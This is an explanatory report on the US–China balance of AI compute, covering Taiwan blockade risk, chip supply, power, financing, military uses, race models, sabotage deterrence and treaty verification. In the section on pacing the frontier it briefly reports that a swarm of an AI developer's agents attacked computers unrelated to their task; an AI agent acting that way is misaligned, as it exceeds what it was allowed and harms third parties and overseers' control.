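China claims Taiwan and refuses to rule out taking it by force. It could also cut off the island's trade without invading. Bloomberg Economics (2026) describes a blockade that might begin with Beijing announcing a new customs authority to inspect every shipment to and from Taiwan. Chip factories could stop within weeks even if no missile hit them, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. Gas supplies almost half of the island's electricity, and its gas stores last less than two weeks.

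Bloomberg Economics thinks that war is unlikely for now but that the risk is rising. It models five scenarios, from war to improved relations. In the war and blockade scenarios, it assumes that industries using chips cut their output in proportion to the loss of chips, because a product that lacks one essential part cannot be finished. It then estimates the resulting losses in other industries, such as steel makers that lose sales to car makers, and combines them with the effects of lost trade and falling share prices.

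| | Blockade | War between the US and China |
|---|---|---|
| Output of advanced electronics | Down 60% | Down 75% outside China |
| Output of cars and other goods that use chips | Down 30% | Down 65% outside China |
| Trade between the US and China | Tariffs of 50% | None |

In the war scenario, world GDP falls by 9.6% in the first year. South Korea loses 23%, China 11% and the United States 6.6%. Chatham House's *A Taiwan crisis would cause far more global economic damage* (2026) similarly predicts a much bigger shock than the disruption of the Strait of Hormuz.

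A disruption in Taiwan would hit the supply of new AI chips harder than these averages imply. Bloomberg Economics puts Taiwan's share of advanced logic capacity at 62%, but TSMC has about 90% of capacity for the processes that AI chips use, and nearly all the packaging. ITIF (2025) cites an older estimate, from a US government working paper, that a major disruption would raise American prices for logic chips by 59%. That figure is an average over many kinds of chips, and the newest AI chips would be almost unavailable at any price.

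Existing data centres would keep working, though as one guest put it in ChinaTalk's *What Happens Without Taiwan's Chips?*, "you only have the chips you already have". Those chips would wear out slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s in 2024, faulty processors and memory interrupted the run about 220 times in 54 days. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost only 9% of its chips a year. At that rate, three-quarters of the American stock would still be running after three years.

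A cut-off would therefore stop American compute from growing without destroying the existing lead. It would also stop most of China's supply. Foreign chips, whether bought, smuggled or rented, provided about two-thirds of the compute that Chinese companies used at the end of 2025, and nearly all of those chips came from TSMC.

### Which economy is more exposed?

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The study, by Daniel Carey, uses input-output tables to trace chips and models both a shock to Taiwan and a break in trade ties (decoupling).

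An input-output table lists what each industry buys from every other. Suppose car makers spend 3% of the value of their output on chips and 10% on electronics, and electronics makers spend 20% on chips. Cars then depend on chips for 3% + (10% × 20%) = 5% of their value. Economists extend this calculation to every industry with a matrix A of purchases per dollar of output. The sum I + A + A² + A³ + …, which equals (I − A)⁻¹, includes direct purchases, suppliers' purchases, and so on up the supply chain.

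China's greater exposure makes sense because it builds so many of the world's phones and computers. It is the largest exporter of these goods, according to the research firm Rhodium Group, which estimates that in a Taiwan conflict the loss of trade finance alone could disrupt more than $270 billion of Chinese trade. Bloomberg Economics' war scenario gives weaker evidence of China's greater exposure, with a Chinese GDP loss 1.7 times that of the US.

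Input-output tables record purchases in a normal year, so they do not show who has a stockpile, who could switch suppliers, or who would outbid everyone else in a crisis. Most also combine chips with other electronics, so the OECD needed new data to separate them for *Vulnerabilities in the semiconductor supply chain*.

The 2.7 figure also describes the whole economy, and a country could lose little GDP but all its new AI chips. Measured by new AI chips, the United States is more exposed than China, because it relies on TSMC for almost all the chips it adds, while China makes some at home. The difference may grow, because Chinese regulators are considering whether to bar companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from using foreign foundries, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*. Nvidia's next platform, Vera Rubin, relies on 150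 suppliers in Taiwan.

### How much has moved to Arizona?

In 2022 the United States had no capacity to make the most complex logic chips. Industry estimates of the capacity of TSMC's first Arizona factory range from 20,000 to 30,000 wafers a month, somewhat less than a tenth of the company's capacity at 5 nanometres and below. But the four big American designers used only about 12% of leading-edge wafers in 2025, so the factory could have supplied more than half of their needs if it had made only AI chips.

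The US is weaker in packaging than in wafer production, because wafers made in Arizona have had to be sent to Taiwan to be packaged with memory. TSMC signed a ten-year agreement with the American packaging company Amkor in June 2026, but Amkor does not plan to start production at its new Arizona plant until 2028. The memory will still come mostly from South Korea. According to *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026), more than 5% of the equipment and materials supplied to American chipmakers also come from China.

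Forecasts for US chipmaking differ widely. President Trump expects the United States to have half of the chipmaking business by the end of his term in 2029. Taiwan's economy minister thinks the United States is unlikely ever to match TSMC's capacity in Taiwan (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*, 2026). TSMC predicted in 2025 that Arizona would have about 30% of its most advanced capacity once all the factories then planned were finished, and it has since committed another $100 billion (Lapedus, *TSMC Posts Results, Invests $100B More In Arizona*, 2026). The minister's forecast looks the safest. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that shortages of labour and water could delay the new factories until they are too late to affect the AI competition.

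Partial independence would also be useful. AEI's *No Gas, No Chips* (2026) argues that self-sufficiency is unrealistic, but that mineral reserves and second suppliers approved in advance could greatly reduce China's leverage. Similarly, a few packaging lines in Arizona would keep some AI chips coming during a blockade of Taiwan, if Korean memory could still get through.

### Electricity and permission to build

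American companies may get more chips than they can power. If the United States has 37 million H100e at the end of 2026, doubling that in a year would take roughly 31 gigawatts, even with new chips a third more efficient than the B300. The country added about 49 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, much of it solar, which on average produces far less than its rated capacity. In northern Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, the utility Dominion Energy has warned some large customers that they may wait up to seven years for a connection.

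Some developers get around the queue by installing gas turbines on site, as xAI did in Memphis. Others could get around it by agreeing to use less power when the grid is under strain. *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025) calculates that the existing American grid could serve 76 gigawatts of new demand if those customers gave up 0.25% of their yearly consumption, at peak times. That would be enough for more than two years of growth at 31 gigawatts a year. The 76 gigawatts is an upper limit, though, because the spare capacity is spread across the country and may be far from any suitable site.

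Local opposition is harder to solve with engineering. On 3 November 2026, Americans voted on 41 measures about data centres in ten states, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026). Opponents object to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

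Forty-one measures cannot stop a national industry, and a developer that one town rejects can try another. But each move takes time, and delay is expensive because new chips earn the most in their first year. If enough projects go abroad instead, the US share of compute by location will fall, though its share by ownership may not, because the same American companies would probably own the foreign sites.

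China has far more electricity to spare than the United States. It added about 429 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, nearly nine times the US figure. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* calls energy China's "expanding edge". Li Cheng, a political scientist at the University of Hong Kong, argues that energy and industrial uses of AI could erode the American lead (Chow 2026, *US AI lead vulnerable to China amid ‘structural challenges’*).

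China's advantage in electricity adds little compute while it lacks chips. All the Ascend chips that Huawei makes in 2026 need about 2 gigawatts, or half a percent of the roughly 400 gigawatts China added to its grid in 2024. Abundant power does let China run inefficient chips and keep old ones longer. Cheap power lowers costs only a little, because electricity is about an eighth of the yearly cost of a cluster of Nvidia B300s. The spare power would become much more valuable if Chinese factories could make ten times as many chips.

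### Money

In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta told investors to expect a combined capital spending of roughly $490 billion to $520 billion that year. The investment firm Bernstein expects Huawei, ByteDance and Alibaba to spend $111 billion, according to the newsletter Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. The American companies would therefore spend about 4.5 times as much as the Chinese ones, a much smaller gap than the one in compute. But a dollar buys less compute in China. At the cost per H100e of Amazon's New Carlisle site and Huawei's Horinger campus, the American companies' spending would buy about seven times as much compute as the Chinese companies' spending.

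AI developers depend on that spending continuing. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's computing bill was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and is growing fourfold a year. A securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) shows about $895 billion in future commitments, mostly for computing. That is 13 times Anthropic's yearly revenue at its third-quarter rate. The company can meet these commitments only if its revenue keeps growing very quickly or investors keep lending.

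Investors became warier of AI that autumn. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, a US share index heavy in technology companies, fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record (The Next Web, *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*, 2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) attributes the fall to worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.

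Epoch AI had concluded in August, from a case study of Anthropic, that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in frontier compute. The sell-off has not disproved this. Companies have already ordered the chips for the next few quarters, and the largest buyers fund much of their spending from profits on advertising and cloud services. Smaller cloud companies that borrow to buy chips are more vulnerable.

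A slump would reduce the world total much more than the US share, because American companies make up so much of the market. The table is based on the assumption that, without a slump, every country would double its stock in 2027, starting from a world total of 52 million H100e at the end of 2026, with 37 million in the United States and 3.4 million in China.

| What happens in 2027 | World stock (million H100e) | US share | US to China |
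|---|---|---|---|
| Every country doubles its stock | 104 | 71% | 10.9 to 1 |
| A quarter of the new American chips go to third countries because of power or permits | 104 | 62% | 9.5 to 1 |
| American purchases halve and nobody else takes the chips | 85.5 | 65% | 8.2 to 1 |

Even a severe slump lasting a year would leave the United States with about eight times as much compute as China. If a data centre's owner went bankrupt, a new owner would probably buy its chips at a lower price, much as the fibre-optic cables of the 1990s remained in use after many of the companies that laid them had failed. A slump lasting several years would be more serious, particularly if the Chinese government kept paying for chips while American investors did not.

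### Chinese machines, memory and methods

The most important chipmaking machine China lacks is an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography system. Reuters' *How China built its 'Manhattan Project' to rival the West in AI chips* (2025) reported that a team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype in a Shenzhen laboratory in early 2025. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. The government aimed for working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

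ASML took 13 years to get from its first EUV prototypes to mass production. At that pace, China would reach mass production in 2038, and at twice that pace in about 2031. American Affairs describes strong political backing for Huawei's leading role in the chip industry. But a factory needs many machines that work all day, and Huawei's roadmap relies on stacking circuits instead of printing finer ones, which suggests that it is not counting on EUV soon.

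EUV alone would not close the gap, because China also needs far more high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI forecasts that in 2028 Nvidia will produce 100 times as much computing power as Huawei if Huawei has only Chinese memory. Nvidia would have 11 times as much HBM and get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte of it. Even if EUV somehow eliminated the whole ninefold advantage, Huawei would still produce only 9% as much computing power as Nvidia.

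Past forecasts were wrong in both directions.

| Forecast or aim | When due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| China makes 40% of the chips it uses (government plan, 2015) | 2020 | About 16%, by the research firm IC Insights' estimate |
| The Chinese firm SMEE delivers a 28-nanometre lithography machine (press reports, 2020) | 2021 | SMIC was still testing a comparable Chinese machine, from another firm, in September 2025 |
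| American controls hold Chinese logic chips at about 14 nanometres (October 2022) | No date | Huawei sold a phone with a 7-nanometre chip from SMIC in August 2023 |
| A Chinese EUV machine enters trial production (press reports, March 2025) | Third quarter of 2025 | A prototype that had made no working chips by December 2025 |
| The Chinese memory maker CXMT mass-produces modern HBM (press reports, 2025) | 2026 | Production has just begun, in small volumes |

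China has tended to make a first version sooner than American officials hoped, but to reach commercial volume much later than Chinese planners promised. So it is plausible that China will make a working EUV chip by 2030, but not that it will have enough EUV machines by then to supply a large AI industry. Once the machines work, production could grow fast. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) points to China's protected home market and vast production capacity, and argues that the United States cannot match that scale without allies.

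Better methods could make the lead matter less without changing anyone's share. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. If compute needs fell as fast, after about 11 months a Chinese company could do a job that now takes ten times the compute it can spare. American companies could use the same savings to attempt harder jobs, so they would keep their advantage at the frontier but lose it for any task that needs only a fixed level of ability, such as translating documents or inspecting parts in a factory.

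### How long would a reversal take?

The table below starts the United States with 100 units of compute and China with 10, roughly the present ratio, and assumes that no chips wear out. In the first three rows, each country doubles its compute in the first year, so the United States adds 100 units and China adds 10. In the last row, supply from Taiwan ends, so the United States adds nothing and China adds only the 3.2 units that its own designers are expected to produce in a year.

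| Assumption | Ratio after three years | China overtakes the US |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries' additions double every year | 10 to 1 | Never |
| American additions grow by half every year, Chinese additions double | 7.2 to 1 | In year 11 |
| American additions stay level, Chinese additions double | 5 to 1 | In year 7 |
| American additions stop, Chinese additions start at 3.2 units and double | 3.1 to 1 | In year 5 |

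In the third row, the United States starts with 100 units and adds 100 a year, while China starts with 10 and doubles its total every year. The United States still leads by 700 units to 640 after six years, but China leads by 1,280 to 800 after seven. The US lead lasts a long time and then disappears quickly because China's additions are small until the last few doublings.

Doubling every year is a plausible assumption for China, at least at first. The chips that Chinese companies openly own rose from 244,000 H100e at the start of 2024 to 1.16 million at the end of 2025, or 2.2-fold a year. But that pace would be hard to sustain. In the seventh year of the third row, China would have to add about 220 million H100e, about 12 times what Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2030 in its most optimistic scenario. A gradual reversal therefore requires American growth to stall for most of a decade and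 Chinese chip production to far exceed any current forecast.

In the Taiwan row, China could catch up with less production. Its output in the fifth year would be about 18 million H100e, the top of Epoch AI's optimistic range for 2030. But war could damage Chinese production too, and the United States would have five years to expand factories and packaging at home. If Chinese output stayed at its present level instead of doubling, China would need 28 years to catch up.

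Looser export rules could narrow the gap faster than any of this. If the US and China split the next 110 units equally, the ratio would fall from 10:1 to 2.4:1 in a year. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, Rhodium Group compares a transactional approach to China with strict enforcement of chip controls, and considers a path between the two more likely than either.

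## How does unequal compute affect military power and the risk of war?

The American lead in AI compute helps most with military work done in data centres, such as finding flaws in an enemy's software, and little with weapons that carry their own chips. Researchers disagree about whether the lead makes war less likely. The lead may give the United States time to develop AI carefully, or it may prompt China to act before the gap grows.

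### Which military tasks need a data centre?

A drone that steers itself needs very little compute. When jamming cuts the link to the pilot, a small onboard computer compares each camera image with the last and keeps the drone pointed at its target. Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reports that such autonomy raises the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a $249 board that could do this, performs about 33 trillion 8-bit operations a second. A million of these boards would have as much compute as 17,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or half a percent of the compute in China at the end of 2026.

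| Task | Where the calculation runs | What ten times the compute gives |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding a drone or missile | On the weapon | Almost nothing, once developers have trained the model |
| Searching satellite images and intercepted messages | Mostly data centres | Ten times as much material searched in the same time |
| Finding and exploiting software flaws | Data centres | Ten times as many agents searching |
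| Planning and war games | Data centres or a server at headquarters | More plans compared, with diminishing benefit |
| Designing weapons and materials | Data centres | More designs to choose from, though engineers still have to build and test them |
| Simulating nuclear explosions | Supercomputers with fast 64-bit arithmetic | Little, because the newest AI chips are slow at 64 bits |

Suppose that finding a usable flaw in a program takes one AI agent 1,000 days of work. A state running 1,000 agents finds it in a day, and a state running 100 finds it in ten. The slower state can still attack if nobody fixes the flaw within those ten days. But the faster state can find the flaw in its own systems first, and search nine more programs in the same ten days. Parrack expects the American lead to provide several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. That ratio probably overstates the protection,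 because people still have to install the fixes, and an attacker can pick a hospital or water company that has not installed them.

Armed forces would use only part of a country's compute. If the American military used 1% of the compute in the United States, about 370,000 H100e, China could match it with 11% of its own. A state with a tenth of its rival's compute can therefore match its rival in the few tasks it cares about most, but it would have to take the chips from its companies and could not do this for every task at once.

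*AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) measures a country's AI power by its total computing speed and number of advanced models, much as analysts compare air forces by the number and generation of their aircraft. This measure suits cyber operations and intelligence better than drones, which depend more on factories and batteries than on compute. China makes most of the world's small commercial drones.

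Nuclear weapons also limit what a state can achieve militarily with more compute. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), James Fearon argues that even a state with a massive AI advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. To disarm the rival, it would have to find and destroy almost every weapon at once, despite decoys and random movements, using a plan it could never test. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 operational warheads in 2024, so a strike that destroyed 99% of them would leave at least six.

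### A lead of months and adoption that takes years

A country with slightly better AI models may lose that lead before its armed forces can use them. The US Government Accountability Office found in 2025 that major American weapons programmes take almost 12 years on average to deliver even a first version. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, began in 2017 with software to find objects in drone video. An American official first publicly confirmed in 2024 that it had helped choose targets for air strikes.

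Slow military adoption does not remove the American lead in AI models. If the United States and China both took five years to field a model, the United States would still field each one several months earlier. Sceptics argue that China should have an equally good model before the American military has fielded the first one, because Chinese models are three to ten months behind and armed forces need years to buy a system, test it and train people to use it. That may be true, but China's military would still have to field its own model.

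Slow adoption matters more because countries can adopt AI at different speeds. A military that needed four years to adopt a model would be using it before one that needed five, even if it got its model eight months later. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) studied four military competitions for RAND, including quantity against quality and hiding against finding, and suggest that the US military might have to change important parts of how it operates to exploit AI. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why a marginal advantage in models should outweigh manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances. It probably would not outweigh them for tanks and ships.

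Cyber operations are an exception, because an agency can start using a new model within days. The quantity of compute is another, because the American lead is about two years of growth. The sceptics' argument is therefore stronger for new weapons than for work that armed forces can do with rented chips and existing software.

### Can the leader afford to slow down?

Supporters of the American lead argue that it lets the US delay a risky model without being overtaken. This is true only if China cannot erase the lead by copying or theft, and if the lead gives the US enough time to make AI safer.

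In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He was also alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computers unrelated to their task. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend, according to a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones.

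The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled these measures and a longer waiting period that Amodei wants the law to require. Lifland (2026) gives the median results in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
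| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model, from January 2027 | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

Lifland estimates that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by much less, only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continued, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day wait badly inadequate.

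If every American company had stopped for six weeks, the pause would have equaled nearly half of the 93 days by which the best public American models led Moonshot's in early December. None of the forecasts gives much reason to think one company's delay put the national lead at risk. The larger difficulty is that safety might require a much longer pause. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger, but in November he put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. Lifland thinks many years are necessary. On either view, the lead in models is too short to allow such a pause without an agreement with China.

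Parrack argues that the real lead is in compute. He estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart and can do research about 1.9 times as fast. Research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute because it is difficult to divide research among ever more agents and experiments. At Pilz and Khan's ratio of 10 to 1, the same rule would make research 3.2 times as fast. With equally good methods, Parrack's American developer could match the Chinese one with 29% of its own compute and use the rest for safety and customers.

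China could weaken this argument by pooling its chips. By ChinaTalk's count, a single Chinese project with half the country's compute would have had about 80% as much as OpenAI at the end of 2025. The United States could respond by pooling too, but Amodei notes that some kinds of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government help.

Theft is a more immediate problem. Parrack calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can copy a model's parameters or a company's research secrets overnight. Pausing to improve security could therefore protect more of the lead than it would give up. He also points out that rushing has caused delays in practice, with OpenAI losing weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release.

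### Are close races more dangerous?

A state is likely to be less cautious when its lead is narrow than when it is wide. *Situational Awareness* argues, in its chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", that the greatest risk comes from a tight race in which each side is too frightened of the other to be careful. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman worked out a simple version of this idea in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016).

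In one model of an AI race, the first team to build a very powerful AI wins everything. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. Safety slows a team down, and the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if its rival wins safely, where e is enmity, or how much a team minds losing. At e = 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

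Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader starts ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s and wins, the follower can expect s(1 − e). The follower could instead cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, win the race, and expect about s − Δ. It holds back only if

s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ / e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ / e, or full safety if its head start, Δ, is at least e.

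| Head start (Δ) | Chance of disaster if e = 0.5 | Chance of disaster if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 50% |

The percentages follow from the model's units and are not forecasts, but the formula includes the two effects that the debate is about. In the formula, a bigger head start makes the leader more careful, while greater enmity makes it less careful. A lead gained in ways that frighten the rival may therefore improve safety less than it seems to.

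Armstrong and his colleagues also found that the danger rises as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. Sarah Kreps reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in the collection that includes Fearon's chapter. She argues that uncertainty causes miscalculation, so a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, expects speed to make companies and states cut corners. Armstrong's and Kreps's conclusions differ partly because his team's model describes an accident with AI, while she is mainly concerned with war between states.

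Several of the model's assumptions are doubtful. It assumes a single race with a single winner, whereas companies release new AI models every few months and learn from one another's mistakes. It also assumes that making AI safer always slows development, which Parrack disputes, and that the follower cannot attack.

### Would the weaker side strike first?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, start from the follower's ability to attack. They expect any state that bids for AI dominance to provoke sabotage by its rivals, and call the resulting stalemate Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The argument depends on four premises:

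1. Superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work, would let the state that owned it dominate the others.
2. A rival would notice such a project in time.
3. The rival could disable it, through covert sabotage, cyberattacks or, as a last resort, missiles.
4. The rival would rather risk retaliation than let the project succeed.

If all four conditions are true for both countries, neither can gain by racing ahead. If only the first and fourth are true, a frightened state might attack too early or in the wrong place.

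Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons weakens the first premise, but Karl Mueller, also in that collection, points out that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might strike anyway.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), mainly disputes the second premise. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as a line that no state should cross. MIRI objects that companies automate their research a little at a time, so no single step clearly justifies an attack. Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage would force states to allow them. But a state cannot make that threat credible without already knowing what its rival is doing, so MIRI finds the reasoning circular.

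Sabotage may also achieve too little. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If the US stock of AI chips were doubling every year and an attack destroyed 11% of it, the United States would replace the lost chips in about two months. Destroying the New Carlisle site would remove about 2% of the stock. The attack could interrupt a training run there, but developers save copies of a model as they train it and could resume elsewhere. In the war games that MIRI's analyst describes, the two countries often sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued, but more slowly.

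A large difference in compute makes deterrence through the threat of sabotage less balanced. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) concludes that stability requires each side to be able to see and sabotage the other's projects. A state with ten times the compute can use more AI agents to defend its networks, which could leave its rival with only cruder options. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects became very hard to sabotage covertly, deterrence would depend on the threat of missile strikes and become dangerously unstable.

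Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that no superpower would do nothing while a rival gained an insurmountable advantage. They say the impulse to sabotage would exist whether or not anybody adopted their strategy, which aims to channel it into something more stable. That is a good reason to prepare for sabotage, but it does not show that the threat of sabotage would stop a race.

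*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* cites historical cases that include American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Germany's during the Second World War. These cases are of limited help because in none of them did a weaker state attack a stronger, nuclear-armed one in peacetime. Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is a closer precedent, because Japan was the weaker country and an American embargo had cut off most of its oil. But Japan was using up its oil reserves, while China's chips keep working without new deliveries. The United States also did not yet have nuclear weapons in 1941.

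A blockade of Taiwan would disrupt the supply of new chips rather than the data centres already running. Export controls may reduce China's losses from a blockade, because its companies would have fewer TSMC chips to lose access to. However, the United States would keep its existing lead, and a war would badly damage China's own economy. A blockade would make sense as a way to win the AI race only to leaders who expected the next few years of growth in American compute to decide it.

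Two other strategies aim to make an attack less tempting. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience. In the race model, credible assurances would reduce e by making losing less terrible. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) would have the United States strengthen its AI industry against attack and prepare to counter new Chinese capabilities, whichever country is ahead. Both strategies would be useful even if superintelligence never arrives.

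### Chinese views

China's government treats AI as important to future war, but it publicly opposes the kind of dominance that American strategists discuss. Its 2019 defence white paper, *China's National Defense in the New Era*, describes "intelligent warfare" as on the horizon. In a 2021 position paper submitted to a UN arms conference, China asked major countries to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage" through AI. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 states China's opposition to technological monopolies and the disruption of supply chains, evidently a reference to American export controls.

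Chinese policy also emphasizes widespread use of AI. The State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025 aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. If Chinese leaders are prioritizing adoption over having the best model, as JPMorganChase thinks, an American lead in frontier models should frighten them less than Hendrycks and colleagues assume.

Some Chinese scientists also worry about losing control of AI. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University joined Western researchers in a statement that no AI should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. That November, Xi Jinping and President Biden agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

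None of these documents explains what China would do if the American lead kept growing, or whether compute affects its plans for Taiwan. Governments write such papers partly to influence foreign readers, and a scientist who signs a statement does not commit the armed forces to it. Direct evidence would have to come from military writings, internal debates or the behaviour of Chinese officials in a crisis. Predictions of a Chinese preventive attack are based mostly on reasoning about what any great power would do. MIRI itself calls for more study of Chinese perceptions and tolerance for risk.

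### Could the two countries verify an agreement?

The concentration of compute could make an agreement easier to check. The United States and China together host about 82% of the world's AI compute, so a treaty between them would cover most of it. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute is useful to regulate because it is detectable and measurable, governments can deny it to users, and very few firms make the chips.

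One proposal is an international chip registry. Inspectors could record chips as they left TSMC's factories and packaging lines, then check where they went. Older, unregistered chips would matter less every year, because if the world's stock doubled annually, they would make up at most an eighth of it after three years. China would also have to admit inspectors to SMIC, CXMT and other manufacturers it is trying to protect from American pressure.

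Existing estimates are far too rough for this purpose. The two newest figures for compute in China differ by about 1.8 million H100e, enough to fill 180 hidden data centres with 10,000 H100s each. Each site would draw about 14 megawatts, no more than many factories do. Running at a third of its rated speed, one site would need 2.4 years to train a model on the scale of Grok 4. But if better methods cut the necessary compute by a factor of three every year, as in the earlier illustration, then two years later the same site could train an equally capable model in just over three months. Any limit on training compute would therefore have to fall over time, and inspectors would have to find smaller and smaller sites.

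Sastry and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that small, specialised models can be dangerous, particularly in military use. A treaty on large data centres would barely restrict self-guided drones.

In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that even large sites are hard to inspect because the same chips can work for a bank and a cyber command on the same day. An inspector with enough access to tell the two uses apart would also see commercial and military secrets. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for example by running it on distinct hardware. But a state that wanted to hide its military work would have an obvious reason to cheat.

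The two countries would also have to agree on a limit. Equal limits would require the United States to give up most of its lead, while limits in proportion to current compute would require China to accept a tenth of the American level. The naval powers faced a milder version of this problem in 1922, when the Washington Naval Treaty set the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in a ratio of 5 to 5 to 3. Although battleships were easy to count, Japan came to resent its share and announced in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

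Anthropic argues that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed if the United States first defends its compute advantage. That could be right if China would otherwise expect to catch up by waiting. But a country confident of staying ahead has less reason to accept limits itself. Anthropic also benefits commercially from restrictions on its Chinese competitors. A shared fear of accidents may be a better basis for talks. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed in July 2026, asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. IFP recommends using the existing dialogue between the two governments to prepare verification measures before anybody needs them.

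A shared waiting period for new models, like the one Amodei proposes, would let negotiators avoid arguing over national shares of compute, because both countries would keep their chips and delay only one use of them. But inspectors would have to know what the chips were calculating, and the location checks now before Congress would show only where the chips were.
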